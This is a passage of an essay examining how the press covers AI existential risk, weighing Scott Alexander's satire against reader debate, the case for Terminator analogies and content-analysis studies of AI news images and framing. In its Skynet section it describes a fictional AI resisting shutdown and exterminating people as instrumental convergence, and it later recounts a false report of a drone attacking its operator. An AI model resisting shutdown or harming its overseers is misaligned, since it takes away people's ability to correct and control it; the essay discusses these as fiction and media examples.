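| Carbon dioxide "not that high yet" | No: the current level does not show what a higher one would do |
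| Nuclear war and lost jobs | No, because the bombs cause both |
| Late paycheck and a depression | No: one has nothing to do with the cause of the other |
| Statue of Liberty in ice | No: the picture misleads readers about what the danger is |
| Asteroid and landslides | No: stable cliffs will not stop an asteroid |
| Meteorology nerds | No: the label has no bearing on the forecast |
| The 5th Battalion | No: the other ways to invade remain open |
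| The fascinating superplague | Yes: the tone would suit a very remote danger |

The nuclear war item needs a qualification when applied to AI. AI could cause unemployment without causing a catastrophe, so the two have separate probabilities. A reporter who thinks mass unemployment is nearly certain and puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has good reason to write mostly about jobs.

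### Do reporters treat other dangers any better?

A commenter called jason said that the examples seemed to be pretty much how the media do report on these things, a short remark that is more awkward for Alexander than Bugmaster's long ones. Daniel H had already suspected this about the picture of the frozen statue. He was more confident that the carbon dioxide example was unrealistic, saying that not even people who deny global warming argue that "there isn't that much CO2 yet". But a familiar sceptical argument, that carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, is quite close to that.

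If jason is right, the jokes still identify bad reporting, since a misleading picture is misleading even if every newspaper prints one. But Alexander's title implies that journalists would not write about other dangers in this way, and Daniel H asked why people pay attention to such headlines "in only this field". Both compare AI coverage with coverage of other dangers, and the absurdity of a parody is weak evidence for that comparison. Readers may laugh at a parody about a hurricane because they have never seen a hurricane covered that way, but they may also laugh because they recognize the style from real hurricane stories.

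The press's references to films also have a more sympathetic explanation. Someone in the LessWrong reading group cited Alexander's criticism and asked why reporting on AI took these forms. One answer was that nobody had ever seen an AI takeover except in popular culture, so reporters used the only reference points their readers had. The questioner wondered why reporting should need a historical precedent to look sane, and thought some existed anyway. Corporations, for example, are more powerful than any individual, pursue profit and are hard even for insiders to control. The industrial revolution was a precedent for machines replacing workers, and the press did seem to treat job losses more seriously than the other possible effects of AI.

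A more exact hypothesis then emerged from the discussion, that a danger seems frivolous if it has a famous film series but has not happened in real life. War would not seem frivolous, despite its many films, because it does happen. The questioner tested this on other technologies that had worried people in advance. Nuclear weapons appeared in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* decades before anyone built one, yet people apparently took them seriously by the time governments had begun serious projects to develop them. Recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, had *The Andromeda Strain*, a story about a deadly microbe, which seems to have increased public concern without making it look silly. The questioner thought the extreme effects of climate change had no franchise and weren't considered very frivolous either, though Alexander's joke about them uses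 a still from *The Day After Tomorrow*.

These counterexamples weaken the hypothesis, but the group rightly left the matter open. Nobody had checked how the public regarded nuclear weapons or recombinant DNA between the first proposals and the first use, the period that corresponds to AI in 2014. An exchange in Alexander's comment section gives a little evidence about that period. A sceptic called Michael R wrote that he would be no more afraid of AI than of Lord Voldemort until someone showed him a machine that could converse like HAL in *2001*. Another reader asked whether he would have been equally unafraid of nuclear weapons before the first test. He admitted that, as a civilian, he probably would have doubted them, but added that the American government had been sure enough to employ tens of thousands of people on the bomb. By his standard, he would have been wrong to dismiss the bomb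 in 1944 unless he had known about a secret project. Machines have since met the condition he set for AI, at least in conversation.

### The case for Skynet

*Terminator*, the film journalists used most often, may have been a good choice even if they had better precedents available. The main complaint about it is that its machines hate people. skluug quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, mocking the idea of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and points out that this doesn't happen in the films. In the first, Skynet, a military defence computer, decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Both are examples of instrumental convergence, because Skynet attacks people who might stop it from doing whatever it is trying to do,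 much as Bostrom's argument would predict.

skluug accepts some other complaints. The time travel is ridiculous, and the war between people and machines is far too even, presumably because there would be no film if people had no chance. But if a real superintelligence would win easily, then the honest thing to say is that AI risk is worse than *Terminator*. skluug suspects that many people reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound crazy, and thinks this will fail. Someone who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will only confuse the listener.

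In *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring, the American political writer Matthew Yglesias discusses skluug's post. He argues that the useful part of the Terminator story is the nuclear attack Skynet launches offscreen, not the android with a shotgun who gets most of the screen time. He criticises a BBC article for reassuring readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body, since Skynet did not need one to fire missiles. Yglesias also thinks the films are realistic about politics, because the heroine's plan to blow up the company building Skynet cannot stop rival armies from building something similar. He adds that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, and admits that he "kinda skimmed it" himself.

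Neither writer shows that the comparison persuades anyone, and both say they aren't sure how much public awareness matters. The best evidence skluug offers is the philosopher Toby Ord's recollection that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention around the time asteroid preparedness won political support. But a real comet had also just struck Jupiter and made the news, so it is hard to know how much the films helped.

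Still, the defence changes what Alexander can fairly criticise with his first joke. Skynet is a good example for a reporter explaining how a machine could turn on its makers without hating them. Yglesias wrote a sample conversation in which an AI safety researcher, asked whether the problem is like *Terminator*, answers "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is Skynet's decision, not androids shooting people in the street. But a photograph of the android at the top of an article draws readers' attention to the part of the film that the researcher says to ignore.

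## Does the press cover AI risk this way?

The use of misleading pictures is the easiest to measure of the habits Alexander mocked. Researchers can measure it with a content analysis, which means coding texts or pictures by fixed rules and counting what they contain. A coder can record that an article has a picture of a robot at the top without judging whether the article's reasoning is sound.

### Robots and people

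One group of researchers collected the 818 pictures that six German national newspapers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*, printed with articles that mentioned AI in the headline or subtitle. The articles came from 2019 and from the year beginning in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three coders listed the objects in the pictures. People were by far the most common, at 44% of objects in 2019 and 45% in the later year, usually because the article was about them. Robots fell from 16% to 7%.

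These figures understate how often robots are used to depict AI, because the totals include images that don't try to show AI, such as portraits of company founders. Attempts to show AI itself made up 37% of the objects in 2019 and 23% later. Robots were about two-fifths of those attempts in the first period and three-tenths in the second. The number of robots rose from about 35 to 67 while their share fell, because coverage grew so quickly. Almost all of the later robots looked human.

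Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, found instead that robots were the most common type of image in AI news from 2015 to 2019 and were becoming more common. Part of the difference may come from the sources of the pictures. Zhai and colleagues took theirs from AITopics, a website that gathers news about AI, while the German sample comes from serious print newspapers and magazines, which often illustrate an article with a photograph of the person it is about.

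The methods differ too. Zhai and colleagues used software to sort the pictures into ten groups by visual similarity, then decided what each group showed. The software would probably group humanoid robots together because they look much alike, but it might split portraits across several groups according to their background or lighting. The German coders put all human beings into one category. The same pictures could therefore be classed as mostly robots by the first method and mostly people by the second.

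An earlier study by Kong (2019) suggests both results could be right. Kong found people in 72% of the AI images in The New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily, but the AI applications pictured were typically humanoid robots.

None of this quite tests Alexander's joke, in which the frozen Statue of Liberty appears above an article about a danger, because the counts cover every kind of article about AI. In the German sample, pictures of robots mostly accompanied articles about AI in general or about reinforcement learning, a training method often used in robotics. Only 8% of articles about generative AI such as ChatGPT had a robot picture. The pictures therefore matched the text better than critics had expected. But if articles about human extinction are rare, every one of them could have a picture of the Terminator without changing the total much.

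### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe?

The largest study of which AI dangers journalists write about is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They retrieved 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the 12,385 articles that reported some harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. These were the five most common in American outlets:

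| Category of harm | Share of US articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The table doesn't confirm the jokes about nuclear war and the asteroid, because those are about a change of subject within one story. American journalists wrote almost twice as often about inequality, jobs and the environment as about unsafe systems, but an article only about call-centre workers losing their jobs hasn't changed the subject. The five figures add up to 128%, so many articles must belong to more than one category. An article that warned of extinction in its first paragraph and mentioned unemployment in its tenth would count once in each. To detect a change of subject, a coder would have to record which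 danger came first and how much space each one got.

The 20.0% includes articles about ordinary malfunctions, so the share about extinction must be lower, possibly much lower. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets' articles in this category were mostly complaints about unreliable systems, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or "annihilate" humankind. The sample is also incomplete because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving more than 17.5% of the articles on their list.

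One of the first readers to comment on *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* suggested why ordinary harms get so much space. Most academics who work on "AI", the reader said, study particular kinds of software and discuss its dangers as they would those of any other technology. A reporter who asks them about the dangers of AI will hear about these ordinary harms and find only a few people, mostly outside the academic mainstream, who talk about extinction. The reader did not really blame reporters for writing down what they found.

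### The complaint that the press exaggerates

Many critics of AI coverage think journalists are too alarmed rather than too relaxed. Popular Science criticized other outlets in 2015 for alarmist reporting on an open letter about AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites the June 2023 cover of TIME, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted, and the headline "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that such coverage can push lawmakers to adopt strict rules, and that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed".

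That last claim fits the counts badly if it is read as a statement about quantity. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016, a period that includes the summer of Alexander's post. They paid three people to label each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s, but it appeared only 231 times in thirty years. Even that may be too many, because a paragraph counted if a single labeller said it expressed the fear. When the researchers checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs did not express it.

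To explain "loss of control" to their readers, Fast and Horvitz used the same shorthand as the journalists, though they are computer scientists and had no wish to ridicule the idea. Their examples were Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*.

Newspapers mentioned catastrophe just as rarely shortly before ChatGPT's release. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Nine per cent raised the broader category of unforeseen risks or a "run-away train". Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, the distraction in Alexander's nuclear war joke. The most common criticism of AI, found in 53 per cent of the 208 articles, was that it did not work well enough.

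The tone changed after ChatGPT's release. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared articles from the six months before the release with articles from the six months after. They used 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail. Software labelled the kinds of situation described in every sentence that mentioned AI, and the share of labels for someone giving a warning tripled. The researchers also read 400 sentences that contained language about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two-thirds afterwards. In the other sentences, AI was often harmless or even the remedy, as when software detects a disease.

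The critics are therefore right that coverage became more alarmed, but much of the new alarm was about fraud, cheating in exams and other uses of chatbots. The share of danger sentences about vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%, depending on who did the coding. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, came up in about 1.9% of articles in both periods. Reporters can discuss extinction without using that term, but such a low and steady figure fits poorly with the idea that speculation about the far future had taken over the news.

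Percentages also may not reflect what readers noticed. The sample contained an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after, so although the share mentioning artificial general intelligence stayed at 1.9%, the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read the news without looking for AI would have come across the subject far more often. A content analysis also usually counts a TIME cover story as one article, the same as a short item on a website.

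At least some newspapers also took the danger seriously in a way Alexander might have welcomed. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that between June 2020 and September 2023, The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Those are two of the dangers in the satire. Unlike Alexander, Magalhães objects that journalists presented AI as inevitable and so served the interests of the companies selling it.

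### One picture, two complaints

The same picture can prompt complaints that journalists make AI risk look silly and that they make it look terrifying. A still from *Terminator* above an article may suggest both that machines are going to kill people and that this is the kind of thing that happens in films. A nervous reader may remember the first idea and a sceptical reader the second. The headline about evil superhuman robots could likewise frighten people who know nothing about the subject and give everyone else a reason to laugh at it.

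So people who worry about AI and people who think the worry is overblown can both want the robot removed, for opposite reasons. Neither can prove their point by counting robots, because labelling a picture "humanoid robot" doesn't record whether it scared or amused readers. Zhai and colleagues came a little closer to measuring reactions. One of their three frames, the angles from which news presents its subject, was sensationalism, in which colours and symbols provoke an emotional reaction. But they inferred the reaction from the pictures rather than asking readers how they felt.

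The choice of picture probably matters. Rodriguez and Dimitrova, who study news images, concluded in 2011 that when a picture and a text suggest different things, the picture often overrides the text. If so, a careful article under a film still may do less good than its author hopes, however readers interpret the still.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Critics of alarmism worry that stories about extinction make people care less about harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Alexander's asteroid joke describes the reverse, in which concern about landslides distracts people from the asteroid.

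Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' version in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated various risks.

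In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment, where the same kind of headline lowered ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

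This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes an individual forget about bias. It tells us little about newspapers or governments, which have limited pages and budgets and may have to choose between the two topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also saw a handful of headlines once, rather than months of coverage.

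Another result is more relevant to Alexander's nuclear war joke. Participants reasonably thought existential harms much less likely than immediate ones. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, participants rated the two kinds about equally. Taken literally, those ratings make a catastrophe for humanity about as significant as misinformation. Some of this may be due to the scale, since someone who gives a serious present harm nine out of ten has almost no room to rate anything worse. Still, readers may not be much better at keeping harms in proportion than Alexander's mock reporter, who mentions unemployment alongside the end of civilization.

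### Dismissal, which nobody has counted

No study appears to have measured how often journalists dismiss or ridicule the risk of extinction, which is the main question the satire raises. Vicsek and colleagues come closest. They report that the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from the 208 articles they studied, and that when the words did appear, they were usually being criticised as unrealistic and as a source of hype. But a writer who calls superintelligence hype may be rejecting a company's boast rather than a warning. In one of the articles, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were complaining about marketing when they told engineers to build useful models "rather than claiming they're creating über-intelligence".

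The 53% of articles that mentioned AI's shortcomings can't all be counted as examples of Alexander's carbon dioxide joke. Reporting that a program makes mistakes is ordinary product coverage. A reporter makes the error in the joke only when using those mistakes to answer a warning about future AI.

In a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horvathova studied how British news media portrayed AI as an existential risk, including the role of science fiction. She used discourse analysis, a close reading of selected articles for the assumptions and interests behind their language. This method can show that a way of writing exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

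Without a count of such coverage, there are only examples. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risk in public, gives two from 2023. In one, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This resembles the asteroid joke, since it directs attention from a large danger to smaller ones. But the mock reporter seems not to notice that landslides are a different problem, whereas the editors knew what they were setting aside and said why, though they may have been wrong about priorities.

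The other example, from The Washington Post, was about how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". It described the risk as coming from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who found the claims closer to religion than research. This coverage is much more like Alexander's joke about meteorology nerds.

The reporters in Alexander's satire are flippant or easily reassured, but that same year some real reporters made the mistake of believing too much. Several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its own operator because the human stood in the way of its objective. Parmy Olson recounted for Bloomberg, in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, that the attack first turned out to have happened in a simulation, and then it emerged that there had been no simulation. An Air Force colonel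 had described a thought experiment at a conference as if it were real.

These examples are all from 2023, and none of the content analyses includes an article from 2025 or 2026. The change that Ryazanov and colleagues found took only six months, so the older counts are a poor guide to how newspapers write about AI risk now.
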